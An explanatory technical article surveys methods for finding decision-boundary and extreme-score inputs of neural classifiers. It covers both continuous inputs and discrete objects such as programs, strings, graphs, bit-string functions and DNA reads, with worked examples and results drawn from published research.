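# Finding and using decision-boundary and extreme-score inputs for neural classifiers of discrete objects

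## Scores, boundaries and what continuous inputs make easy

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless programs, or toxic and safe molecules. Its developers train it on labelled examples. The rule it ends up with is spread across many numerical weights, and nobody can read the rule from them. One way to study it is to produce inputs that the network scores very high, very low and right in the middle, and look for what differs between them. Researchers developed most of the methods for doing this on images, where an input is a list of pixel brightnesses and each brightness can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Programs, strings and graphs are discrete; a program either contains a given statement or doesn't. Many of the image methods depend on a continuity that these objects lack, so the continuous case is the place to start.

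### Scores, regions and boundaries

Suppose the class of interest is "malicious". For an input x the network computes one real number z(x), the logit, and squashes it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

score(x) = sigmoid(z(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x)))

The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. A logit of 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.953, and a logit of −3 gives 0.047. Inputs that score above 0.5 get the label "malicious" and those that score below it get the other label. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to 1. The input gets the label of the class with the highest score.

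A label's decision region is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns that label. A confidence region is the set of inputs whose score lies in a stated range, such as above 0.95 (statisticians use the same phrase for something unrelated). A level set is the set of inputs that receive one exact score. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (2020) calls this a "prediction level set".

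Two definitions of the decision boundary are in use. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) define the boundary between two classes as the inputs on which the two scores are equal. If the classifier gives a single score, these are the inputs that score 0.5. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the boundary using only labels. An input x is on it if every ball around x, however small, contains two inputs with different labels. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, also require that an arbitrarily small change can switch the label.

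On continuous inputs the two definitions almost always agree. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) mention an exception, an input that scores exactly 0.5 while everything around it scores higher, but they set it aside as extremely unlikely. Burfitt and colleagues explain that for a two-class network with smooth activation functions, the boundary is almost surely a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Images of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 dimensions, so their boundary has 783. Such a surface has no volume, so an image picked at random has no chance of landing on it, and finding a boundary image requires a search.

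### Why the test set is not enough

The easiest place to look is the test set, the labelled examples that developers hold back from training. Its inputs are realistic and already available, but very few of them lie near a decision boundary. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) searched 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) for cases where two classes both scored between 40% and 60%. They found 12, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, yielded 162, covering only 12 pairs. When they searched for such inputs directly, using a sampling method described later, they found examples for 38 pairs of digits and 28 pairs of garments.

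Confident mistakes were just as scarce. For 84 of the 10,000 digits, the classifier gave a score of at least 85% to a label that differed from the dataset's. Booth and colleagues relabelled those 84 by hand and found that 60 were errors in the dataset, which left 24 images for studying the classifier's confident mistakes.

An input with an extreme score shows what is enough to produce a label, and it is most informative when a person would disagree with that label. Booth and colleagues generated a scene that contained only cylinders and cubes, yet the classifier scored the label "one sphere" at 97.1%. When they deleted a small red cylinder, the score fell to 0.1%. Inputs with middling scores show which change matters. When the same researchers generated digits at steps between a confident 8 and a confident 9, the lower circle generally shrank towards a single stroke, which fairly describes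 how that classifier separates the two digits.

An input with a high score can still be close to a decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe an image of an 8 that their network labelled 3 with a score of 98%. The image was 0.16 from the boundary with class 8 and 0.56 from the boundary with the next nearest class. More than 73% of the misclassified digits in that study had scores of 80% or higher, and nearly all of them lay close to a boundary. Extreme-score inputs and boundary inputs therefore provide different information, so one kind can't replace the other.

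### Bisection and gradients

Take two images, x₀ with a score below 0.5 and x₁ with a score above it. Every point on the straight line between them,

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx₁, with α running from 0 to 1,

is again a list of pixel brightnesses, so the network can score it. The score changes continuously along the line. It starts below 0.5 and ends above, so somewhere it has to equal 0.5.

Bisection finds where the label changes between x₀ and x₁. Each step scores the midpoint, which replaces x₀ if it has the same label as x₀ and replaces x₁ otherwise. The two ends still have different labels and are now half as far apart, so twenty steps shrink the gap about a millionfold. The method is old but still in everyday use. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025), for example, bisects between correctly classified inputs of two classes until the two ends are within a small distance of each other.

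A line can cross the boundary more than once, but bisection finds only one crossing and doesn't show whether there are others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted the output of a ship-or-plane classifier along lines between photographs. Most lines between the classes crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times, and 11% of the lines joining two correctly classified ships left the ship region.

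Bisection needs a second image from the other class, and the crossing it finds may be far from both starting images. With the gradient, a search can start from one image. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, recording how fast the output changes as that pixel brightens, and it is computed with the same arithmetic that training uses. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input to switch its label. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the training loss. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead search for the closest boundary point by minimising the length of the change, ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to score(x̂) = 1/2. For image data, this took under a second on a laptop.

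In the ship-or-plane experiments, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient's direction until the score crossed 0.5. The boundary points they reached were, on average, only 1.06 times as far from the starting image as the closest ones they could find. For 7% of images, the path left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary. The gradient is a worse guide far from the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues observed that in networks trained well past their best test performance, gradients there became vanishingly small, and the computer returned many of them as zero. The sigmoid explains this, since at a logit of 20 the score differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1.

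### Two methods built from these parts

DeepDIG, the 2019 method of Karimi and colleagues, combines both tools. It is designed to find inputs that tie on two classes and also look like real data. Bisecting between arbitrary training images tends to give unrealistic inputs, since the midpoint between a pair of trousers and a pullover is a blur of both. DeepDIG therefore starts by finding endpoints that are close together. It trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with a loss that penalises both differences from the original image and outputs that the classifier doesn't give the target label. The result is a slightly altered image just across the boundary. A second autoencoder, trained the same way in reverse, moves that image back across the boundary. DeepDIG then bisects between the two autoencoders' outputs until the class scores differ by less than 0.0001.

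On a small convolutional network for the digits 1 and 2, DeepDIG succeeded for 98.66% of pairs, compared with 79.33% for bisection between random training images. On a larger network for photographs of cars and birds, the figures were 70.60% and 12.06%. Bisection fails in these experiments when a midpoint lands in a third class, so on a classifier with only two labels, plain bisection would always reach a crossing. DeepDIG's remaining advantage there would be realism, and the evidence for that is the researchers' own judgment that the images looked convincing.

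*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses boundary points to explain a single prediction. It generates 150 points around the input by adding random noise of length at most 0.2. From each point it runs an adversarial attack that switches the label, then a second attack from the result that switches it back. The two attacked points in each pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression, sigmoid(w·x + b), to all 300 attacked points and uses the weights w as the explanation. A large weight means that the feature matters near this part of the boundary.

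The usual alternative, LIME, fits a linear model to random perturbations of the input, which may all fall on one side of the boundary if the input is far from it. Khadka and colleagues compared the methods on 18 classifiers of tabular data, with 100 test inputs per dataset and 10 random seeds. They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 when the simple model reproduces the classifier's scores perfectly. The best variant of ABLE averaged 0.906 and LIME 0.502. The comparison slightly favours ABLE, because each method was tested on points from its own neighbourhood and a small neighbourhood is easier to fit. But widening ABLE's radius from 0.2 to 1.0 only lowered its average from 0.908 to 0.890, so neighbourhood size probably explains a small part of the gap. A variant that uses only queries and bisection, without gradients, reached 0.831.

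### What the search relies on

All of this depends on three properties of the input space. Any two inputs have a midpoint that is also an input. The classifier's output has a gradient with respect to the input. A norm measures the size of a change to an input, and changes can be arbitrarily small.

Some methods treat discrete data as if they had these properties. One of ABLE's test datasets describes mushrooms by 22 categorical features. Khadka and colleagues encode the categories as numbers, using schemes such as one integer per category, rescale them, and then add noise and follow gradients as usual. The classifier can score a mushroom whose colour is 3.4, but no such mushroom exists, and a high R² on such points is little evidence of how the classifier treats real mushrooms. For a dataset of personal incomes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary required exactly one category to be switched on for each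 categorical feature, and the search slowed to about five seconds. They could still reach a score of exactly 1/2 because the dataset also has continuous features, which the search can adjust to make up the remaining difference in score. In one example, the search changed a person's race and work class and reduced the working week from 60 hours to 59.8.

Take the continuous features away and the exact tie may not exist. A toy classifier, small enough to list in full, makes this plain. Its inputs are programs of four statements, each of which is either "step" or "loop". If a is the number of loops, then

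score = sigmoid(2a − 3)

There are 2⁴ = 16 programs, and they produce five scores.

| Loops (a) | Programs | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

No program scores exactly 0.5, because that would take one and a half loops. Changing one "step" to "loop" in a program with one loop raises the score from 0.269 to 0.731. If a were a real number, bisection between 0 and 4 would try 2, then 1, then 1.5, which scores exactly 0.5. With programs, even the first midpoint is ambiguous, because six different programs lie halfway between the one with no loops and the one with four, and later there may be no midpoint, since no program lies between two that differ in a single statement.

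Under both definitions, the boundary is now empty. No program ties, and a ball with a radius smaller than one edit contains only the program at its centre. Yet 5 of the programs have one label and 11 have the other, so a usable definition has to locate the change of label between neighbouring inputs. A real classifier with millions of possible inputs will produce far more than five distinct scores, and some may fall very close to 0.5, though this isn't guaranteed.

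### Random walks as a substitute

In a discrete space we can still edit an input and compute the new score, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs little more than that. MCMC draws samples from a collection too large to list, so that each item appears in proportion to a weight we choose. It starts with any item and proposes a random edit. If the edited item has a higher weight, the walk moves to it. If it has a lower weight, the walk moves with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and otherwise stays put. The process then repeats. Suppose the weight is the toy classifier's score and the edit switches one randomly chosen statement. The walk always accepts a move from one loop to two, and accepts the reverse with probability 0.269/0.731, or about 0.37. In the long run it visits the program with four loops about 21 times as often as the program with none. The method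 uses only ratios of weights, so we don't have to add up the weights of the whole collection. Diaconis (2009), in *The Markov Chain Monte Carlo Revolution*, describes how a Stanford student, Marc Coram, used it to decode messages from prisoners. The items were about 40! cipher keys, the weight was how closely the decoded text resembled English, and the edit swapped two symbols. In a trial on scrambled Shakespeare, readable text appeared within two thousand steps. Accepting some moves to lower weights helps the walk leave items that no single edit improves, but it can still get stuck. When Austin repeated the exercise in *Decoding, Gerrymanders, and Markov Chains*, only about half the runs worked and the others seemed to get stuck on gibberish. Diaconis admits that there are very few practical problems where we know how long a walk must run before its samples are trustworthy.

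## Choosing what counts as a small change

The random walk on the toy classifier's programs changed one statement at a time. If it had swapped two statements or inserted a new one, it would have reached different programs. This choice matters less with images, because a sequence of images that approaches a target under one norm approaches it under every norm. Distance measures on discrete objects need not agree in this way, so the researcher has to specify which edits count as one step.

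An input's neighbourhood is the set of inputs that one permitted edit can produce from it. *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (Petke, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) describes a search among programs in terms of a set S of programs, a function V that gives each program its set of neighbours, and a function f that gives each program a value. In that paper, f measures how good a program is, for example by how many tests it passes. For a classifier, f is the score. For the toy classifier, S contains 16 programs, and V gives each one four neighbours.

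### Edits for strings, graphs and programs

The simplest edit to a string replaces one symbol. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. A string of n symbols from an alphabet of k symbols has n(k − 1) neighbours at distance 1. If we also allow insertions and deletions, the smallest number of edits that turns one string into another is their edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. The words "stop" and "tops" differ in all four positions, but their edit distance is 2, because we can delete the "s" at the front and add one at the end.

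In a graph, the usual edit flips an edge, adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is there. One flip turns the chain A–B–C into a triangle. A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 neighbours, one for each pair of nodes. Counting the flips between two graphs is easy if the nodes have fixed names. Otherwise, we first have to find the matching between the two sets of nodes that needs the fewest edits. Graph edit distance is NP-hard, as *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) points out, so no known method stays fast on all large graphs.

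A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which each statement or operator is a node with its parts below it. A natural edit replaces a whole subtree, as when a + b * c becomes a + d. Tree edit distance counts single nodes instead. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and renamings that turn one tree into the other, which here is 3. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes, converts this distance Δ into a similarity that takes account of size:

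similarity = 1 − Δ / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The two expressions have five and three nodes, so their similarity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The division makes short and long programs comparable but hides small edits in long programs. One renamed node in a tree of 1,000 leaves the similarity at 0.999, even if that node was a security check. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), which compares vulnerable functions with benign ones, therefore computes the distance only over the part of the tree that a patch modified.

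We can also measure the distance between two programs without counting edits. One way is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, such as the code-trained language model CodeBERT, computes from a program. Another way is to run both programs on the same test inputs and count how often their outputs differ. On the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, x * 2 and x + x always give the same output, while x * 2 and x * x differ on half of the inputs. Both distances only compare programs we already have, so a search still needs a list of edits to turn one program into another.

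These distances can disagree badly. *Source Code Clone Detection Using Unsupervised Similarity Measures* (Martinez-Gil, 2024) compares two pairs of Java programs. In the first pair, one program prints a line five times with five print statements, and the other uses a loop to print the same line, apart from one capital letter. In the second pair, one program converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the other dollars to euros. A similarity of 1 means identical.

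| Similarity based on | Five prints and a loop | Temperature and currency |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Edit distance | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT embedding | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Output | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only comparing outputs ranks the pairs in the order a programmer would expect. The embedding barely separates them, but Martinez-Gil used CodeBERT without adapting it to the task, so a better-tuned embedding might separate them better. Comparing outputs was also the most accurate method on a larger set of programming assignments. Because 77% of those assignments were plagiarised, calling every one a copy would be 77% accurate, and only five of the 21 measures did clearly better.

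### One function, four edits

The following Python function counts the marks below a limit and adds up all the marks.

```
def summarise(marks, limit):
    count = 0
    total = 0
    for m in marks:
        total = total + m
        if m < limit:
            count = count + 1
    return count, total
```

Consider four edits, each applied to the original function:

- Rename the variable `count` to `n` everywhere.
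- Change `m < limit` to `m <= limit`.
- Insert dead code, here the line `unused = 0` at the start.
- Reorder the first two statements, which don't depend on each other.

The table gives three distances from the original. Token distance is edit distance over names, numbers and symbols, ignoring line breaks and indentation. For the tree distance, each node's label gives only its kind, such as a name, a number or a "less than". The behaviour column counts how many of ten tests give a different output. Each test uses the marks 3, 5 and 8 with a different whole-number limit from 1 to 10.

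| Edit | Token distance | Tree distance | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 4 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| "Less than" to "less than or equal" | 1 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Insert dead code | 3 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Reorder two statements | 2 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The new comparison is the smallest edit by token count and the renaming is the largest, yet only the new comparison changes what the function does. The renamed and reordered functions are identical to the original by tree distance, and the dead code is the largest edit. Tree distance also depends on what the labels record. If they also recorded the names, the tree column would read 4, 1, 3 and 2, the same as the token column.

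Students who copy each other's assignments use the same kinds of edit to hide the copying. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (Cheers, Lin and Smith, 2021) tested 11 detectors against such edits and found that many small changes to a program's structure defeated the tools. Detectors that compare dependence graphs, which link each statement to the statements it relies on, may be more robust. For example, swapping `count = 0` and `total = 0` leaves such a graph unchanged, because neither statement uses the other's result.

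The behaviour column depends on both the tests and the program. With limits of 1, 2 and 4, the new comparison would change nothing. The program matters too. For example, in a function that returns b if a < b and otherwise returns a, changing "less than" to "less than or equal" affects which variable is returned only when a and b are equal, so the result is the same. Software testers call this an equivalent mutant, meaning a code change that no test can detect. We therefore can't classify edits as preserving or altering behaviour without looking at the program.

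### Broken programs, varying lengths and unequal neighbourhoods

Most random edits break a program. Petke and colleagues generated a million random patches for ten Java projects, each made of one to five edits that copied, deleted, replaced or swapped pieces of code. The program compiled after 9.4% of single edits to a line of text and 26.1% of single edits to a whole statement. Each further line edit cut the compilation rate by about half, and each further statement edit cut it by about a quarter. Line edits often leave a bracket unmatched, while statement edits usually keep the syntax valid but can still move a variable to a place where it isn't defined.

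Edits are more likely to leave a valid program when they are chosen to fit the surrounding code. In *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants* (2014), inserting a randomly chosen statement into the JUnit testing library produced code that compiled 11% of the time, compared with 56% for statements matched to their surroundings. *Diffusion On Syntax Trees For Program Synthesis* (2024) rules out syntax errors by replacing a small subtree with one generated from the same grammar rule.

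A network that takes text as input will score code that doesn't compile, with no warning that the code is broken. A search that permits such code may find that removing a bracket moves the score across 0.5. That finding is true of the network but fairly useless to anyone who wants to know how it treats working programs.

Hamming distance is undefined for strings of different lengths, and inserting one symbol at the front shifts all the others. The number of tokens the network receives may also change in ways the programmer doesn't expect. CodeBERT splits unfamiliar names into pieces, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`, and renaming one variable can lengthen the input everywhere the variable occurs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, warn that an extremely long name can change the network's output for this reason. Once we permit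 insertions, the set of possible programs is infinite, so a search needs a limit on size.

In the toy classifier every program has four neighbours, but real programs have very unequal numbers. The search spaces for Petke and colleagues' projects ranged from 16,693 to 46,219,904 possible single-statement edits. A sampler has to correct for this, or it will visit programs with many neighbours too often. Unequal numbers also complicate comparisons of robustness, because a program with more neighbours has more chances to change label. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) reports that programs the networks already got wrong allowed, on average, 1.4 times more transformations than programs they got right. A raw count of label changes would therefore mix the effect of the initial error with the effect of having more neighbours.

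### Checking that behaviour stays the same

No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. If one existed, it could also decide whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. For any program P, we could use the method to compare a program that returns 0 at once with one that first runs P, ignores the result, and then returns 0. These two programs behave alike exactly when P finishes.

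Researchers resort to tests to judge whether an edit changes a program's behaviour. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit to 418 short Python programs. Five were meant to preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop, and four were meant to change it, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". They kept an edit only if it changed the syntax tree and the tests finished within 30 seconds. The edited program also had to pass every test if the edit was meant to preserve behaviour, or fail at least one if it was meant to change it.

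The labels for changed behaviour are more reliable than the labels for unchanged behaviour. A failed test proves that behaviour changed, but an edit can pass every test and still change it, as Saghatchian and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also discards behaviour-altering edits in code that the tests never run.

In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, Harrand and colleagues (2019) made 180,207 random statement edits to six Java libraries. Of the resulting programs, 98,225 compiled, and 23,445 of those (about 24%) still passed all the tests. Edits to statements covered by many tests produced such programs about as often as edits to statements covered by few, which is evidence against weak tests being the explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many tests of the same statement may all check the same thing.

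A compiler can detect some edits that don't change a program's behaviour. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) compiles each edited C program with an optimising compiler, which removes dead code among other things, and counts programs that produce the same assembly code only once. Programs with identical assembly code behave identically, but programs with different assembly code may do so too.

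### Feature vectors and real programs

Many malware classifiers take as input a feature vector, a list of numbers that a feature mapping φ computes from the program. DREBIN, an Android malware detector, uses a long list of zeros and ones that record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of feature vectors the feature space and the set of real programs the problem space.

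In feature space, changing a 0 to a 1 is a single edit. In a real app, somebody has to add code that contains the feature, supply valid parameters for it and import whatever it depends on. All of that brings in further features. If z is the original app, x its feature vector, T the edit to the app and δ the change we wanted, then the edited app has the feature vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η is the side effects. They can push the score in either direction, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it is generally infeasible to compute their exact influence in advance. They also prove that a real program can switch the label only if some permissible change to the feature vector switches it. The reverse doesn't hold, so a feature vector that scores 0.5 may describe no app that anyone could build.

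Pierazzi and colleagues did build the apps. Their method cuts code with the desired feature out of a harmless app, together with the statements needed to run it, and transplants it into a malicious one. It only adds code, so that the malicious part keeps working. This took a few minutes per app on average.

With edits like these, A can be a neighbour of B when B isn't a neighbour of A. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this asymmetry to define robustness. It writes P ≤ P′ if the available transformations can turn program P into P′, and calls a detector robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every such P′. This definition requires a list of the transformations available to an attacker, but no distance measure.

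Embeddings have the same gap between vectors and programs. Karimi and colleagues could bisect between two images because the midpoint is also an image, but the midpoint between two program embeddings may not be the embedding of any program. Pierazzi and colleagues' definition of φ includes features that a network computes internally, and they note that φ usually leaves some vectors without a matching object. This must happen for programs up to a fixed length, because there are finitely many of them and infinitely many points on the line between two embeddings. We could look for the program whose embedding is nearest to the midpoint, but its score may be far from 0.5.

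### Which edits to permit

Edits that preserve behaviour test a classifier's robustness. If renaming a variable makes a malware detector change its label, the detector is relying on something that has no effect on what the program does. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses eight such edits besides renaming, including swapping independent statements, replacing "switch" with "if" and adding dead code. Another of the eight adds a log statement, which preserves behaviour only if we don't count the log as output.

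Whether the label should stay the same after such an edit depends on the task. A classifier that identifies a program's author can reasonably use variable names, so renaming may remove real evidence. An edit can also produce code that nobody would write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an earlier method that renamed the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which looks bizarre but doesn't change how the program runs. They asked people to rate renamed programs from 1 (very unnatural) to 5. Programs with names chosen to fit the context averaged 3.95, and those with the earlier method's randomly chosen names averaged 2.18.

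Edits that change a program's behaviour test a classifier's sensitivity. For example, if a loop steps through an array of n elements, numbered from 0, while i < n, changing the condition to i <= n makes it read past the end of the array, which is a classic security flaw in C. A vulnerability detector's score should change in response to that one added symbol. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review, reports that the vast majority of the studies it covers use only edits that preserve behaviour, and recommends adding edits that alter it. Robustness tests alone are easy to pass, since a classifier that gives every program the same score would pass all of them.

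The choice of edits also affects which weaknesses a study finds. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) used several groups of rewriting rules to test networks that detect programs that do the same job. On one dataset, rewriting loops did the most damage to five of the detectors. On another, rewriting constants did the most damage to all nine available detectors. Testing only one group of edits on one dataset would have given a different picture of what these networks depend on.

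If the only permitted edit swaps two statements, the toy classifier has no boundary to find, because a swap never changes the number of loops and so never changes the label. A researcher who used only swaps would correctly conclude that the order of the statements doesn't matter, but couldn't discover that the number of loops does.

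## What a discrete boundary is and how large it can be

The toy classifier has no boundary under either definition for continuous inputs. We can fix the score definition by accepting near-ties, or the label definition by replacing "arbitrarily close" with "one edit away". On discrete inputs, these two fixes can give completely different boundaries.

### Score bands and differently labelled neighbours

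A score band contains every input whose score is within some tolerance of 0.5, for example from 0.45 to 0.55. Checking an input takes one run of the classifier and needs no list of edits.

The neighbour definition ignores scores. Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, treat the input space as a graph in which an edge joins any two inputs that are one edit apart. If C(x) is the label of input x and N(x) is its neighbourhood, the boundary is

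B = { x : C(x′) ≠ C(x) for some x′ in N(x) }

An input is therefore on the boundary if it belongs to at least one boundary pair. For the toy classifier, the definitions give these counts:

| Definition | Programs on the boundary |
|---|---|
| Score between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 of 16 |
| Differently labelled neighbour, replacing one statement | 10 of 16 |
| Differently labelled neighbour, swapping two statements | 0 of 16 |

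The label changes between one loop and two. A program with one loop has three "step" statements, and turning any of them into a loop changes the label. A program with two loops changes label if either loop becomes a "step". There are four programs with one loop and six with two, so ten programs have a neighbour with the other label. The other six have only neighbours with their own label.

Swaps split the graph into five separate pieces, one for each number of loops, and all programs in a piece have the same label. Karr and colleagues assume the graph is connected, meaning some sequence of edits leads from any input to any other. In a connected graph, every path between two differently labelled inputs contains a boundary pair, so the boundary is empty only if all inputs have the same label.

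The definitions can also differ in the opposite direction. If a classifier gave all 16 programs a score of 0.51, they would all be in the band, but none would have a differently labelled neighbour.

How well the definitions agree depends on how much one edit can change the logit. Scores from 0.45 to 0.55 correspond to logits from about −0.2 to 0.2. If no edit changes the logit by more than 0.4, at least one member of every boundary pair lies in this band, because no single edit can cross the whole band. In the toy classifier, each replacement changes the logit by 2, which is enough to cross this band. A wider band, from 0.26 to 0.74, would contain exactly the ten boundary programs.

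Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, use a score-based definition for language models, whose inputs are prompts. A prompt is on the boundary if two outputs tie as the most probable. To measure how close a prompt x is to a tie, they take its two most probable outputs, y₁ and y₂, and compute

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²

The boundary is where Φ = 0, and the inputs with Φ below some small ε form a region of low confidence around it. With two classes, Φ is the square of the logit, so ε = 0.04 gives the inputs with class probabilities between about 0.45 and 0.55. As with programs, a prompt that produces an exact tie may not exist, so the region of low confidence matters more in practice. Even finding y₁ and y₂ is hard because there are so many possible outputs. Liang and colleagues calculate that one model with 8 billion parameters has about 10^169,790,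 so they estimate Φ from a sample.

### Thin surfaces and thick shells

The boundary of a classifier on continuous inputs has an area but usually no volume, and Burfitt and colleagues developed a way to compare these areas. They measure the volume of a thin shell containing every point within a small distance ε of the boundary. This volume is approximately 2ε times the area, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. To estimate the volume near the training data, they draw 100,000 random points close to training images and run the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack, on each. Their estimate is the share of points for which the attack finds another label within ε. It is a lower bound because the attack can miss a label change that exists within ε.

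Burfitt and colleagues expected better classifiers to have smaller boundaries. They varied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. In fully connected networks, the pattern changed with the dataset and the training algorithm, so a small boundary isn't a reliable sign of a good classifier.

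Even in continuous space, the boundary can be more than a thin surface. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) studies extremely wide networks with random weights. With the common ReLU activation function, max(0, x), the boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space. With a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, the boundary is a fractal. If the input space has d dimensions and the network has L hidden layers, the boundary has dimension d − (1/2)^L with positive probability. That is d − 0.5 for one hidden layer and about d − 0.03 for five, so the boundary's dimension approaches that of the input space as layers are added. However, these networks are untrained, and developers rarely use step functions because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

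On discrete inputs, a shell around the boundary is at least one edit thick. The neighbour definition counts every input in this shell, so we can measure the boundary's size as a share of all inputs. That share can be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Sensitivity and four functions of 11 bits

There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 strings of 11 bits, few enough to count the boundary exactly. Consider four functions that give each string the label 0 or 1:

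- Parity gives 1 if the number of ones is odd.
- "Copy bit 1" gives the value of the first bit.
- Majority gives 1 if at least six bits are ones.
- AND gives 1 only if all the bits are ones.

The neighbour definition records only whether an input has a differently labelled neighbour. Sensitivity also records how many. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, give the standard definition for bit strings. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions i for which flipping bit i changes the label:

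s(f, x) = number of positions i with f(x with bit i flipped) ≠ f(x)

A string is on the boundary exactly when its sensitivity is at least 1.

| Function | Strings on the boundary | Share | Average sensitivity over all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2,048 | 100% | 11 |
| Copy bit 1 | 2,048 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | 924 | 45.1% | 2.71 |
| AND | 12 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

For parity, every flip changes the label, so every string has sensitivity 11. For "copy bit 1", only flipping bit 1 changes the label, so every string is on the boundary with sensitivity 1. For majority, only strings with five or six ones are a single flip from the other label. There are 462 of each, all with sensitivity 6. The boundary of AND consists of the string of all ones, with sensitivity 11, and the 11 strings with a single zero, each with sensitivity 1.

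Parity and "copy bit 1" have equally large boundaries, although parity depends on every bit and "copy bit 1" depends only on the first. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) divides the average sensitivity by the length of the string, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the label. This probability is 1 for parity, 0.25 for majority, 0.09 for "copy bit 1" and 0.001 for AND. Majority is more sensitive on average than "copy bit 1", even though its boundary is smaller.

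AND has a tiny boundary because 2,047 of the 2,048 strings have the same label. Boundary size is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the classifier divides its inputs. The effect of string length depends on the classifier. Majority's boundary shrinks from 45.1% of strings at 11 bits to 15.8% at 101 bits and 5.0% at 1,001 bits, while the boundaries of parity and "copy bit 1" contain every string at any length.

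Most discrete inputs have more than two possible symbols per position. Hahn and colleagues extend sensitivity to larger alphabets by replacing the symbol at a position with a random one and measuring the variance of the classifier's output. For text, they draw the replacements from a language model, so that only plausible neighbours count. In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the ten replacements drawn for one of the adjectives were all positive, and the sensitivity there was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "bleak", and the sensitivity was 0.58. Allowing any word would have made the first review look sensitive too. Hahn and colleagues also consider replacing several words at once, because replacing all three adjectives in the first review could make it negative even if replacing one can't.

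Functions with high sensitivity seem hard for neural networks to learn. Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, on functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits. The LSTMs learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but after 100,000 training steps they did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones. An LSTM can represent parity, so the difficulty is in training. A trained LSTM is therefore unlikely to have a boundary like parity's, but it could still have one like that of "copy bit 1".

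### The boundary among DNA reads

Karr and colleagues measured the boundary of a practical classifier whose inputs are DNA reads, the short strings of letters that a sequencing machine produces. They simulated 5,869 reads of 101 letters each from three viruses: an adenovirus, the virus that causes Covid-19, and the related virus that causes SARS. Each position contains A, C, G, T or N, where N means the machine couldn't identify the letter. Each read therefore has 4 × 101 = 404 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. A mutation or a machine error can cause such a difference.

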